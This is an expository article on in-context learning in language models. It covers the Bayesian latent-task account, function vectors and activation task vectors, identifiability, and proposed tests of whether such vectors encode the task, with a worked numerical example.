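# Function vectors and task vectors as the latent task in language models

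## In-context learning, latent tasks and the two kinds of task vector

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In 2023 researchers found that a single vector, copied from a model's internal activations while it processes such examples, can make the model do the same task on a prompt with no examples. They call it a task vector or a function vector, depending on how they build it. A separate line of theory describes ICL as statistical inference, in which the examples are evidence about a hidden variable, the task. Whether the vector is that hidden variable remains an open question that experiments can address, although some researchers say it is.

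Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable language model continues with "dirty", although the prompt doesn't mention opposites. The pairs "hot → cold" and "big → small" are demonstrations, and "clean" is the query, the new input the model has to answer.

### Inside the transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds something to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at one position as

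$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the final arrow can collect information from the tokens "cold" and "small" and add it to the arrow's residual stream. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. After the last layer, a linear map and a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities) give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

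The prediction for "clean" therefore comes from the residual stream at the final arrow. The demonstrations sit at earlier positions, so attention heads have to move any information from them to the arrow, where it is added to the residual stream. This makes it reasonable to look for a vector that carries the task, and to test a candidate by adding it to the model's activations, which researchers call steering. But the architecture doesn't require the task to be in one vector at one layer, because heads in any layer can read more from the demonstrations.

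### The Bayesian account

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) with the first Bayesian interpretation of ICL, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that a hidden variable, which they call a concept, generates each pretraining document. For example, a short biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that predicts its words well has to infer early on that the text is a biography. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was" doesn't resemble an ordinary document, but its examples still share a concept, which the model can infer in the same way.

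Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query, $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the hidden variable, the latent task. The prediction is then an average over tasks:

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid S)$$

Here $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the answer a model would give if it knew the task. The posterior $p(z \mid S)$ is the probability of each task given the demonstrations, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the prior $p(z)$ times the likelihood $p(S \mid z)$. Statisticians call the whole sum the posterior predictive distribution. Xie and colleagues integrate over a possibly continuous family of concepts and also treat the query as evidence about the task. The simpler form above assumes that the query "clean" is not evidence about the task, which is reasonable here but would be less reasonable for "bonjour".

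*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a well-trained model should learn to approximate this average, because the posterior predictive is the best possible predictor when pretraining draws tasks from some prior and rewards good prediction. The model's prior comes from its training text.

### Three candidate tasks, with numbers

Suppose only three tasks are possible: give the antonym, give a synonym, or translate into French. Their prior probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). The likelihood of "cold" after "hot" is 0.6 under antonym, 0.06 under synonym (because lists of related words are imprecise) and 0.01 under French. The likelihoods of "small" after "big" are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01, in the same order.

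After the first demonstration, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.12, 0.018 and 0.005. Dividing each by their sum, 0.143, gives the posterior. Multiplying this posterior by the likelihoods of "small" and dividing by the new sum gives the posterior after both demonstrations, assuming the demonstrations are independent given the task.

Suppose that for the query "clean", the antonym task gives "dirty" with probability 0.7, the synonym task gives "tidy" with 0.4 and "dirty" with 0.02, and the French task gives "propre" with 0.8. The averaged predictions are as follows, with the remaining probability going to other words.

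| Evidence | Antonym | Synonym | French | "dirty" | "tidy" | "propre" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.400 |
| hot → cold | 0.839 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.590 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| hot → cold, big → small | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.689 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

The same calculation is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a task's probability to its alternative's. The log-odds of antonym against synonym start at $\ln(0.2/0.3) = -0.41$. Each demonstration favours antonym by a factor of ten, which adds $\ln 10 = 2.30$, so two demonstrations bring the total to 4.20. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) bases its model of ICL on this sum of prior log-odds and evidence. The sum matters for the vector question because everything that enters the residual stream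 is also added to it.

Some evidence suggests that real models average like this. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave Llama-3 70B, Qwen-1.5 72B and GPT-3.5 prompts that mixed, in random order, 20 demonstrations of each of three or four tasks. In all four mixtures, every model put a non-negligible median probability on the correct answers to at least two of the tasks. But the weights were uneven. Llama-3 favoured plain numerals on a mixture of plain addition and addition answered in English, French or Spanish words, despite equal numbers of demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues call the weighted sum over tasks an over-simplification.

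Their other experiment fits the formula less well than it first appears. They trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each contained a single task, then tested it on mixtures of two, and its output probabilities followed the mixing proportions. A posterior over one shared task would be far more lopsided. If each demonstration multiplies the odds of its own task by ten, twelve demonstrations of one task and eight of another give odds of ten thousand to one, rather than 60 to 40. The averaging therefore seems real in this model, but the weights look more like each task's share of the demonstrations than like $p(z \mid S)$ with a single $z$ for the whole prompt.

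### What the theory proves

Xie and colleagues proved their result for stylised text. Each concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. Each pretraining document comes from a single concept. A prompt consists of $n$ demonstrations of $k$ tokens each, drawn independently under one concept $z^*$, with a delimiter such as a newline between them. Such prompts are unlikely under the pretraining distribution, since biographies almost never jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The standard theorems about posteriors therefore do not apply, because they require data from the distribution that the model assumes.

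The proof needs several assumptions. The language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, and $z^*$ belongs to the family of concepts behind that distribution. No delimiter is much likelier under one concept than under another. The way demonstrations begin resembles what follows a delimiter in pretraining text, and no transition has zero probability under $z^*$. On top of these comes a distinguishability condition, which must hold for every rival concept $z$:

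$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(z^* \,\|\, z) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up, token by token, how far the true concept's predictions diverge from the rival's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural joins between demonstrations. When the condition holds, the weight of each rival relative to $z^*$ shrinks exponentially in $n$, much as the synonym task lost a factor of ten per demonstration in the example. As $n$ goes to infinity, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under the prompt's own distribution, so its error rate is the lowest possible. For concepts too similar to satisfy the condition, two further theorems show that the excess error falls roughly as $1/k$, essentially because concepts that are hard to tell apart give similar answers. The theorems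 cover only the top answer in the limit, so they don't guarantee correct probabilities after four demonstrations.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, but stayed flat when the training data contained only one concept. The models also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training family, as expected, since the theory assumes the prompt's concept belongs to that family.

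On GINC, LSTMs (an older recurrent architecture without attention heads) did better than transformers. With 50 vocabulary items, 64 demonstrations and 10 tokens per demonstration, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for a 16-layer transformer. The theory covers both architectures because it describes what a good predictor outputs without specifying how it computes that output. The variable $z$ is part of the process that generated the text, and the proof doesn't require any layer, head or vector in the model to represent $z$ or its posterior.

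Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, objected that the HMM assumption makes it doubtful whether the result applies to natural language. They assumed only a general causal relation between input, answer and latent variable, and compared ICL with a classifier that knows the task. Their theorem states that ICL can never beat that classifier, and matches it only when the posterior puts probability 1 on the right task. The condition for matching it seems too strong. In the table above, "dirty" is the top answer even when antonym has a posterior of 0.839, so ICL, which averages over tasks, gives the same answer as the classifier. The practical advice to choose demonstrations that make the right task as probable as possible still holds.

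Wang and colleagues turned that advice into a method. For each task, they added ten new tokens to the vocabulary of GPT2-large and trained only those tokens' embeddings to represent the latent task. They then scored 100 candidate demonstrations by how probable each one made the task's tokens, and kept the best four. Across eight GPT models and eight classification datasets, these demonstrations improved accuracy by a relative 12.5% over random selection, even though they were selected using only GPT2-large. Selecting demonstrations with randomly chosen vocabulary tokens did not improve accuracy.

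This is decent evidence that something task-like can be learned and that it predicts which demonstrations help, but weak evidence about where a model stores $z$ during ICL. The ten embeddings were learned through separate training rather than produced by the model during ICL. By Wang and colleagues' proposition, they equal the true latent variable only if the model is invertible, meaning that different values of the variable cannot produce the same predictions.

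There is also evidence against the strict Bayesian reading. Falck and colleagues (2024), as reported in *AutoElicit* (2024), found that language models violate the martingale property and concluded that ICL is not Bayesian. Roughly, the property means that if a learner samples further data from its own predictions and conditions on that data, its predictions should not drift on average, at least where the order of the data carries no information. Order affects accuracy even in GINC, where rearranging the same four demonstrations could change it by 10 to 40%, although the product of likelihoods in the worked example is the same in any order. A model could still have a variable that functions as $z$ but update it imperfectly, and any test of the vector has to allow for that.

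### The vectors and their shared name

The term "task vector" comes from work on fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on data for one task. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) used it for the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. This is the weight task vector. Adding all of $\tau$ to the original weights recovers the fine-tuned model by construction. The paper went further by scaling, negating and combining these vectors, which it called task arithmetic.

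Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took their vector from the activations. They proposed that in a prompt like the one about "clean", the early layers compress the demonstrations into the residual-stream state at the final arrow, and the later layers apply the rule in that state to the query. They write this as $T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$, where $T$ is the transformer, $\mathcal{A}$ computes a vector $\theta(S)$ from the demonstrations $S$, and $f$ answers the query $x$ with no further access to $S$. The state at the final arrow is the activation task vector, and inserting it into a run on the query alone makes the model perform the task.

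Todd and colleagues independently found a related vector, the function vector (FV). They picked out the few attention heads that most affect ICL (ten, in GPT-J), averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, and summed the averages. Unlike Hendel and colleagues' vector, the FV combines outputs from heads in different layers, so it adds at once what the model normally adds in stages. It is also a mean over prompts, so each task has one FV, whereas $\theta(S)$ can change with every set of demonstrations. A posterior also changes with $S$, so a fixed mean cannot represent it. Todd and colleagues describe the FV as a trigger for a procedure that the model carries out elsewhere, which would make it more like a reference to the task than the task itself.

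In a footnote, Hendel and colleagues credit Ilharco and colleagues with coining "task vector" for directions in weight space, note a similar motivation, and write that "we overload the term". Readers have confused the two meanings ever since, and the notation makes this worse, because $\theta$ stands for the hidden concept in Xie and colleagues' paper, the weights in Ilharco and colleagues', and the activation vector in Hendel and colleagues'. To clarify the terminology, *Learning without training* (2025) distinguishes "weight task vectors" from "activation task vectors". Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, instead restrict the term to activations, but note that even then its various definitions sometimes lead to contradictory results.

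In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, an activation task vector has 896 entries and a weight task vector has about 494 million. The activation vector modifies a single run of the model, while the weight vector changes the model itself and so affects every later prompt.

It is also easy to equate the latent task in the formula with a task vector without noticing. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) uses $v$ both for the latent concept in the posterior predictive, $\int P(y \mid x, v)\,P(v \mid Z)\,dv$, where $Z$ is the demonstrations, and for the vector added to the model's hidden state. But the integral averages over many values of $v$, while the method adds only one. This hardly matters when the posterior puts 0.984 on a single task. After one demonstration, when the posterior puts 0.839, 0.126 and 0.035 on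 three tasks, a vector that encodes only the most likely task should lead to different predictions from one that encodes all three weights. A vector might also encode neither and just make antonym-like outputs more probable.

The same problem arises with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the same 16 examples either in the prompt or as training data. On antonyms, the prompted model scored 93.6% and the model with all its weights fine-tuned scored 90.5%. On English-to-French translation, the scores were 86.8% and 79.3%. Over six tasks, models fine-tuned by several methods gave the same output as the prompted model on 81 to 83% of test items. Two accurate models will agree on most items whatever happens inside them, so this agreement doesn't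 show that they work the same way. Does the vector found inside the model correspond to the $z$ of the formula? And does fine-tuning change that same thing, or does it reach similar answers in a different way?

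## What a vector must do to count as the latent task

A vector $v$ taken from a model's activations could relate to the formula's $z$ in three ways. It could encode the task itself, a single value of $z$ such as antonym. It could encode the posterior $p(z \mid S)$ over antonym, synonym and French. Or it could be a trigger, as Todd and colleagues describe the FV, which makes later layers produce antonyms but encodes no variable in the formula.

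Suppose an experimenter extracts $v$ after the single demonstration "hot → cold" and inserts it into a run on "clean" alone. If $v$ encodes the task antonym, the model should answer "dirty" with probability 0.7 and practically never "tidy". If $v$ encodes the posterior, the model should answer "dirty" with probability 0.590 and "tidy" with probability 0.050. Either result is compatible with $v$ being a trigger, which only has to make "dirty" likely. With more demonstrations, the task and posterior readings soon predict almost the same answers, so prompts with many clear demonstrations distinguish them poorly.

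Yan and colleagues put tasks and beliefs into one formula. They describe the residual stream at position $t$ in a given layer as

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token. For each task $k$, $\theta_k$ is the average state on long sequences from that task minus the overall average. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and sum to one. Each $\theta_k$ encodes a task, and if the weights equal the posterior probabilities, the state as a whole encodes the belief. After one demonstration, the state would be a blend of all three task vectors, with antonym weighted most heavily. Yan and colleagues prove that, under some structural conditions, two further transformer blocks can turn such a state into the Bayesian prediction. Experiments are needed to find out whether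 trained networks do this, because the proof only shows that a network can.

### Why good predictions are not enough

In the formula for the posterior predictive, the demonstrations $S$ appear only inside $p(z \mid S)$. A predictor that stored the posterior could therefore discard the demonstrations without losing accuracy. Statisticians call such a summary predictively sufficient. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) works out what the summary must contain in several cases. For a discrete set of hypotheses, the posterior over them is enough, and for independent draws from a Gaussian, the mean and variance of the draws are enough. For a hidden Markov model, the predictor needs the posterior over the current hidden state.

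But many other vectors work equally well. If $T$ is any invertible map, a network can store $T(p)$ in place of the posterior $p$ and undo $T$ in its later layers. For example, the posterior after one demonstration (0.839, 0.126, 0.035) contains the same information as two log-odds, 1.90 for antonym against synonym and 3.18 for antonym against French. A rotated or stretched version of either would also work. A network could even keep all the demonstrations, which are trivially sufficient, and never compute a posterior separately.

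Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of compression in three-layer transformers trained on synthetic data. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on a model's activations. The probes recovered the sufficient statistics. A probe on the embedding at the tenth token also recovered that token exactly, but recovered the previous nine only noisily. The models seem to have summarised the data instead of copying it. The probe results don't establish that the later layers used the summary.

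In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether good prediction depends on an explicit task variable. They compared a standard transformer, in which the query could attend to the demonstrations, with a version in which one network compressed the demonstrations into a short vector and a second network answered the query from that vector alone. On test data like the training data, both versions predicted accurately on regression, classification and reasoning tasks, and the standard version did marginally better. Accurate answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred a task variable.

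The version with the bottleneck also did no better on unfamiliar data, even though its short vector often contained the right latent variable. When Mittal and colleagues supplied the true prediction function, performance on unfamiliar data improved greatly, so the second network had evidently not learned to use the variable properly. Likewise, if inserting a vector has no effect, the vector may still contain the task in a form that the later layers can't use.

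Steering has a similar ambiguity. For a small enough vector $v$, the change in the output scores is approximately $J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) points out that adding any $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$ to $v$ does not alter this change, so infinitely many vectors would steer equally well. However, $J$ differs between prompts, which weakens the argument because a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

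The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and tested five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding a random unit vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. For sentiment in Llama, two extraction methods gave vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The differences would also be small if the random vectors were short compared with the steering vector, or if neither sentiment vector had much effect. Still, the results suggest that successful steering is not enough to show that a vector is the model's own code for something.

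### Identifiability and the antonym task

A quantity is identifiable up to a class of changes if any two models that predict the same data can differ in that quantity only by a change in the class. *All or None* (2024) writes this as $p_\theta = p_{\tilde\theta}$ implies $\theta \sim \tilde\theta$, where $\sim$ means "equal up to the permitted changes". For a latent task, relabelling is a harmless change, such as calling antonym task 3 instead of task 1.

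A less harmless change is to split "antonym" in the worked example into two tasks, "antonym of adjectives" and "antonym of verbs". The priors become 0.1 for antonym of verbs, 0.18 for antonym of adjectives, 0.27 for synonym and 0.45 for French. The verb task never produces an adjective, so the demonstration "hot → cold" rules it out. The other three priors are still in the ratio 2 : 3 : 5. If those three tasks are equally likely to produce any given input word, the three-task and four-task models make identical predictions on every prompt that contains only adjectives. No number of such prompts can therefore show whether the latent task is "antonym" or "antonym of adjectives".

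A prompt with a verb can distinguish the three-task model from the four-task model. On "hot → cold, rise →", the three-task model favours "fall", whereas no antonym task in the four-task model could have produced both "cold" and "fall". Similarly, an antonym vector extracted from adjective pairs might represent antonyms in general or only adjective antonyms, and we can't tell which until someone tests it on verbs.

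*All or None* also discusses an existing result that if two next-token predictors assign the same probabilities to every next token, their internal representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. This requires the representations to have equal dimensions and the models to meet a diversity condition, roughly that the output weights of the tokens point in enough different directions. The result only compares models with each other, so it doesn't establish whether their shared representation contains anything like a task.

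### What de Finetti's theorem settles

For some data, the latent variable is less arbitrary than the antonym example suggests. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. De Finetti's theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden $\theta$ and then drawn every observation independently given $\theta$:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)\, d\theta$$

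The distribution over $\theta$ is unique, and $\theta$ corresponds to the long-run frequencies of the observations. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) use this in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*. They trained small transformers on sequences with a known prior over latent tasks, generated 5,000 unprompted sequences of 2,000 tokens from a model, and treated the token frequencies in each sequence as one sample of the latent. They then compared the distribution of these samples with the known prior.

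If each observation is a whole demonstration, $\theta$ is a distribution over input-output pairs. The theorem determines that distribution, but not whether to call it "antonym" or how to divide it into a relation and a part of speech. Neither the theorem nor Xie and colleagues' proof establishes whether any part of the network represents the latent variable.

Real prompts are also finite, and a finite exchangeable sequence need not have such a $\theta$. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn containing one red and one black. Either order is equally likely, but the second colour is always the opposite of the first, which no mixture of independent draws can reproduce. Lists of demonstrations that never repeat a word are somewhat similar, although they differ little from a mixture of independent draws when the vocabulary is large.

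Ordinary text is not exchangeable, because word order matters. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, suggest that a document's topic is nearly independent of word order, so the theorem may still be a reasonable guide for topics. They trained a transformer on 10,000 artificial documents that mixed five topics in varying proportions. In the easiest setting, a linear probe on its embeddings identified the main topic of 82.8% of documents, compared with 87% for a topic model of the same kind as the one that generated them. In the hardest setting, the figures were 70.5% and 79.6%. Probes did well only when the transformer's training data and the test documents came from the same topic model, which suggests that the transformer had learned the topics and that the probes' accuracy didn't come from their own training alone.

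Language models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations, although demonstrations look more exchangeable than words. A list of antonym pairs, for example, means the same in any order. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats exchangeability as a property that special methods must encourage. When predictions depend on order, the theorem no longer guarantees a latent variable behind them. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that ICL defines its latent variable only implicitly and averages it out, and that it is unclear how best to represent it.

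### Theorems about representations

Some newer results connect latent variables to the representations of a language model. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts $c$ generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$, and that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. Bayes' rule then gives, for every value of $c$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y)$$

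A language model computes the left side as $f(x)^{\top} g(y)$ minus a normalising constant, where $f(x)$ is its final representation of the context and $g(y)$ holds the output weights of token $y$. For each token, Liu and colleagues average the right side over the concepts that go with that token. They subtract the equation for a reference token, which removes the normalising constant, and solve for $f(x)$ using as many tokens as the representation has dimensions. The result is

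$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

with a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that are the same for all contexts. The representation is approximately a linear transformation of the log posterior.

The approximation leaves out the terms in $\log p(c \mid x, y)$, and most of the theorem's assumptions serve to justify this. Besides the diversity condition, the theorem assumes that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the probabilities of the concepts given a single token vary little from token to token. It also assumes a coverage condition, under which, for a given context, replacing one of the chosen tokens with the reference token hardly changes the log-probability of any concept.

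The coverage condition is hard to reconcile with tasks that matter, because in this model it implies that the odds between the two tokens are nearly the same under every concept. In the worked example, the odds of "tidy" over "dirty" are 20 to 1 under synonym, while "dirty" is far more likely under antonym. If none of the chosen tokens distinguished between concepts, the representation could hardly vary with the concept. Liu and colleagues explain the condition as applying to the concepts relevant to the context. That avoids the problem but seems to leave the log-probabilities of the other concepts uncontrolled, and a test of graded belief requires those log-probabilities.

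ICL also fits poorly with the assumption that the context acts only through the concepts. The answer "dirty" depends on both the task and the query "clean", so $c$ would have to include the query. The representation would then mix the posterior over tasks with information about the query.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, extend the theorem to individual concepts such as tense, sentiment and topic. They find that $f(x)$ is approximately a linear mixture of the log posteriors of these concepts. One condition is that the entropy of the concepts given the context, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is close to zero. In the worked example, the entropy is 1.03 nats before any demonstrations, 0.53 after one and 0.08 after two. The condition is therefore best met when the posterior is almost entirely concentrated on one task, but the posterior reading differs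 most from the task reading before that point. Recovering single concepts from the mixture is also ill-posed, because many decompositions fit the same representation. Liu, Gao and colleagues choose among them by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any context.

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) study the difference between the representations of two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in the descriptive adjective, the colour and the texture, but share the shape and the object. They assume that the model encodes concepts linearly, that the changing concepts have linearly independent effects on the representation, and that the observed changes span all combinations of those concepts. Under these assumptions, an autoencoder,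 a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, recovers the changes in concepts up to an invertible linear map. If it also represents each difference using as few concepts as possible, and the set of changing concepts varies enough between pairs of texts, it recovers the changes up to order and scale.

The last condition excludes concepts that always change together. If every pair of texts that differed in relation (antonym or synonym) also differed in part of speech, the method couldn't separate relation from part of speech. Joshi and colleagues assume that concepts change by continuously varying amounts, which suits degrees of formality better than a choice between giving an antonym and translating into French. They also assume linear encoding, so their theorem can't be evidence for it.

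All three papers state their theorems for the representation after the last layer. The activation task vector comes from an intermediate layer, and the FV combines heads from several layers, so the theorems don't directly apply to either.

Evidence from pretrained models is also indirect. Liu, Gong and colleagues used pairs of texts that differ in one binary concept to compute a direction for each of 27 concepts in Llama 2 and Pythia models, then trained a linear classifier for each concept on the same pairs. Each classifier aligned much more closely with its own concept's direction than with the others, as the theorem predicts. But almost any model that encodes the concepts in separate directions would produce this pattern, whether or not those directions measure log posteriors.

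### A check with known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined whether finding a concept in a model's activations is enough to control it. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They could also make two concepts correlate in the training data, such as positive sentiment and science. They extracted features from the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B using several kinds of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set.

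The features looked good by correlational measures. Most responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly. However, each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with the feature that correlated best with each concept value and measured how the log-odds of all the values changed. Their selectivity score is the effect on the intended value divided by the summed effects on the values of unrelated concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the model and the correlation in the training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine unrelated values, so the average side effect would be about half the size of the intended one. Some of these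 side effects may be due to the strength of the intervention, which set each feature to five times its highest value in training.

When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. A feature can therefore change several concepts even when it combines with others without interfering. The experiment covered only four concepts, which were properties of sentences rather than tasks inferred from demonstrations. But it is a good reason to require an intervention that changes the task and little else before accepting a vector as the latent task, however high their correlation.

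### Four tests

The first test is sufficiency. The experimenter removes the demonstrations, inserts the vector, and measures whether the model still does the task. A pass means the vector contains enough information for the later layers to do the task. All three readings predict a pass, so the test can distinguish them only if the experimenter also compares the full set of answer probabilities, including those of minority answers such as "tidy". A failure could mean the model distributes the task over several positions or layers. It could also mean the later layers can't use the vector where the experimenter inserted it, much as the second network of Mittal and colleagues made poor use of a correct latent variable.

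A vector is invariant if it stays the same for a given task when the demonstrations, their format or their language change. Invariance favours the view that the vector encodes the task rather than just triggering a procedure, since several different vectors could trigger the same procedure. This inference also requires that different tasks give different vectors. A lack of invariance is harder to interpret, because the vector may encode the format along with the task, or the model may divide tasks more finely than the experimenter does, as with adjectives and verbs. Two prompts may also provide different amounts of evidence about the task, and a vector that encodes the posterior should then differ between them. The comparison is fairest when the prompts provide equally strong evidence and the experimenter compares the vectors' effects as well as their directions.

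Posterior tracking requires the vector to move with the evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. To test this, the experimenter varies the number and mixture of demonstrations and compares the vector's position with a posterior that is either known, as in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks, or estimated from the model's answers. The experimenter has to choose the scale in advance, because Yan and colleagues expect the state to be linear in the posterior probabilities, while Liu, Gong and colleagues expect it to be linear in their logarithms. A correlation alone would be weak support, since many things in a model change as a prompt gets longer. Support is much stronger if moving the vector, for example by swapping one task's vector for another's, changes the answers as the corresponding change in belief would. A vector that jumps from one task to the next without intermediate positions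 would fail this test and fit the task reading better. A vector that moves smoothly but by the wrong amounts could still encode the model's belief if the model updates imperfectly, so the experimenter should also compare the vector with the belief implied by the model's answers.

The fourth test, sharing, is whether fine-tuning on a task changes the same variable that demonstrations of the task change. In the formula, fine-tuning on antonyms could raise the prior $p(z)$ of the antonym task. If it raised that prior from 0.2 to 0.984 and lowered the others to match the last row of the worked example's table, the model would answer "dirty" with probability 0.689 without any demonstrations. Fine-tuning could instead leave the prior alone and change $p(y \mid x, z)$, so that the model produced antonyms whatever task it had inferred. Both changes can give the same answers on antonym queries, so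 those queries alone can't distinguish them.

French demonstrations can show whether fine-tuning has raised the model's prior on the antonym task or changed its answers under every task. With the raised prior, antonym leads French by 1,200 to 1. If each French demonstration favours French by 60 to 1, two of them bring the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of French. If fine-tuning has instead changed the answers under every task, French demonstrations would shift the posterior but the model would still give antonyms. A pass on the sharing test would look like the first case. Fine-tuning would have moved the model's activations along the direction that antonym demonstrations produce, and reversing that movement would remove the new behaviour. If the vector fails the test, fine-tuning reaches the behaviour by another route. The vector could still encode the latent task during ICL, but it wouldn't be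 a variable that both kinds of learning change.

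## Extracting a vector from demonstrations and testing that it works

In 2023, Hendel et al. and Todd et al. each extracted a vector from demonstrations and tested whether it was sufficient to make the model perform the task. Most later methods are variations on one of their procedures.

### Patching a state into a bare prompt

Hendel and colleagues wanted to separate working out the task from applying it, $\mathcal{A}$ and $f$ in their notation. An ordinary ICL run mixes the two. The final arrow comes after the query, so by layer $L$ its residual stream may contain information about "clean" as well as about antonyms. After layer $L$, heads at the arrow can still read "cold" and "small", so a correct answer wouldn't show that the state at layer $L$ was enough. Their procedure deals with both problems:

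1. Write the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, for example "hot → cold, big → small, fast →".
2. Run the model and copy the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is the vector $\theta$.
3. Run the model on "clean →" alone, but replace the state at the arrow after layer $L$ with $\theta$.
4. Let the remaining layers produce an answer. They can read "clean" from its own position, but there are no demonstrations to read.

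To choose $L$, Hendel and colleagues tried every layer on a separate development set and kept the best. If $L$ is too early, the state at the arrow does not yet encode the task. If $L$ is too late, the state presumably already contains the answer to the dummy query, and the model would answer "slow" to "clean". Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of different depths. They also tried omitting the dummy query and blocking the arrow's attention to the real one, but that worked poorly.

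The test covered 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter or naming a country's capital, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector, the models kept around 80 to 90% of their ICL accuracy. Without the vector or demonstrations, they reached only 10 to 20%.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. The patched GPT-J gave the next letter of the alphabet correctly every time, compared with 86% of the time for ordinary ICL. It converted capitals to lower-case letters correctly only 46% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary ICL. Antonyms are a weak test in this format because GPT-J already scored 43% on them when given only the query and arrow. The vector raised this to 68%, and full demonstrations raised it to 78%.

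When a prompt has no demonstrations, $\theta$ is the model's only source for the task, so success there doesn't show that the model relies on $\theta$ when demonstrations are present. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and replaced the state at the arrow with a vector from another. The model usually did the vector's task. It gave the first item of a list in 78% of cases when the demonstrations showed the last item, the capital letter in 77% when they showed the next letter, and the "-ing" form in 95% when they showed the past tense. Without the replacement, it did the demonstrated tasks with 92 to 96% accuracy.

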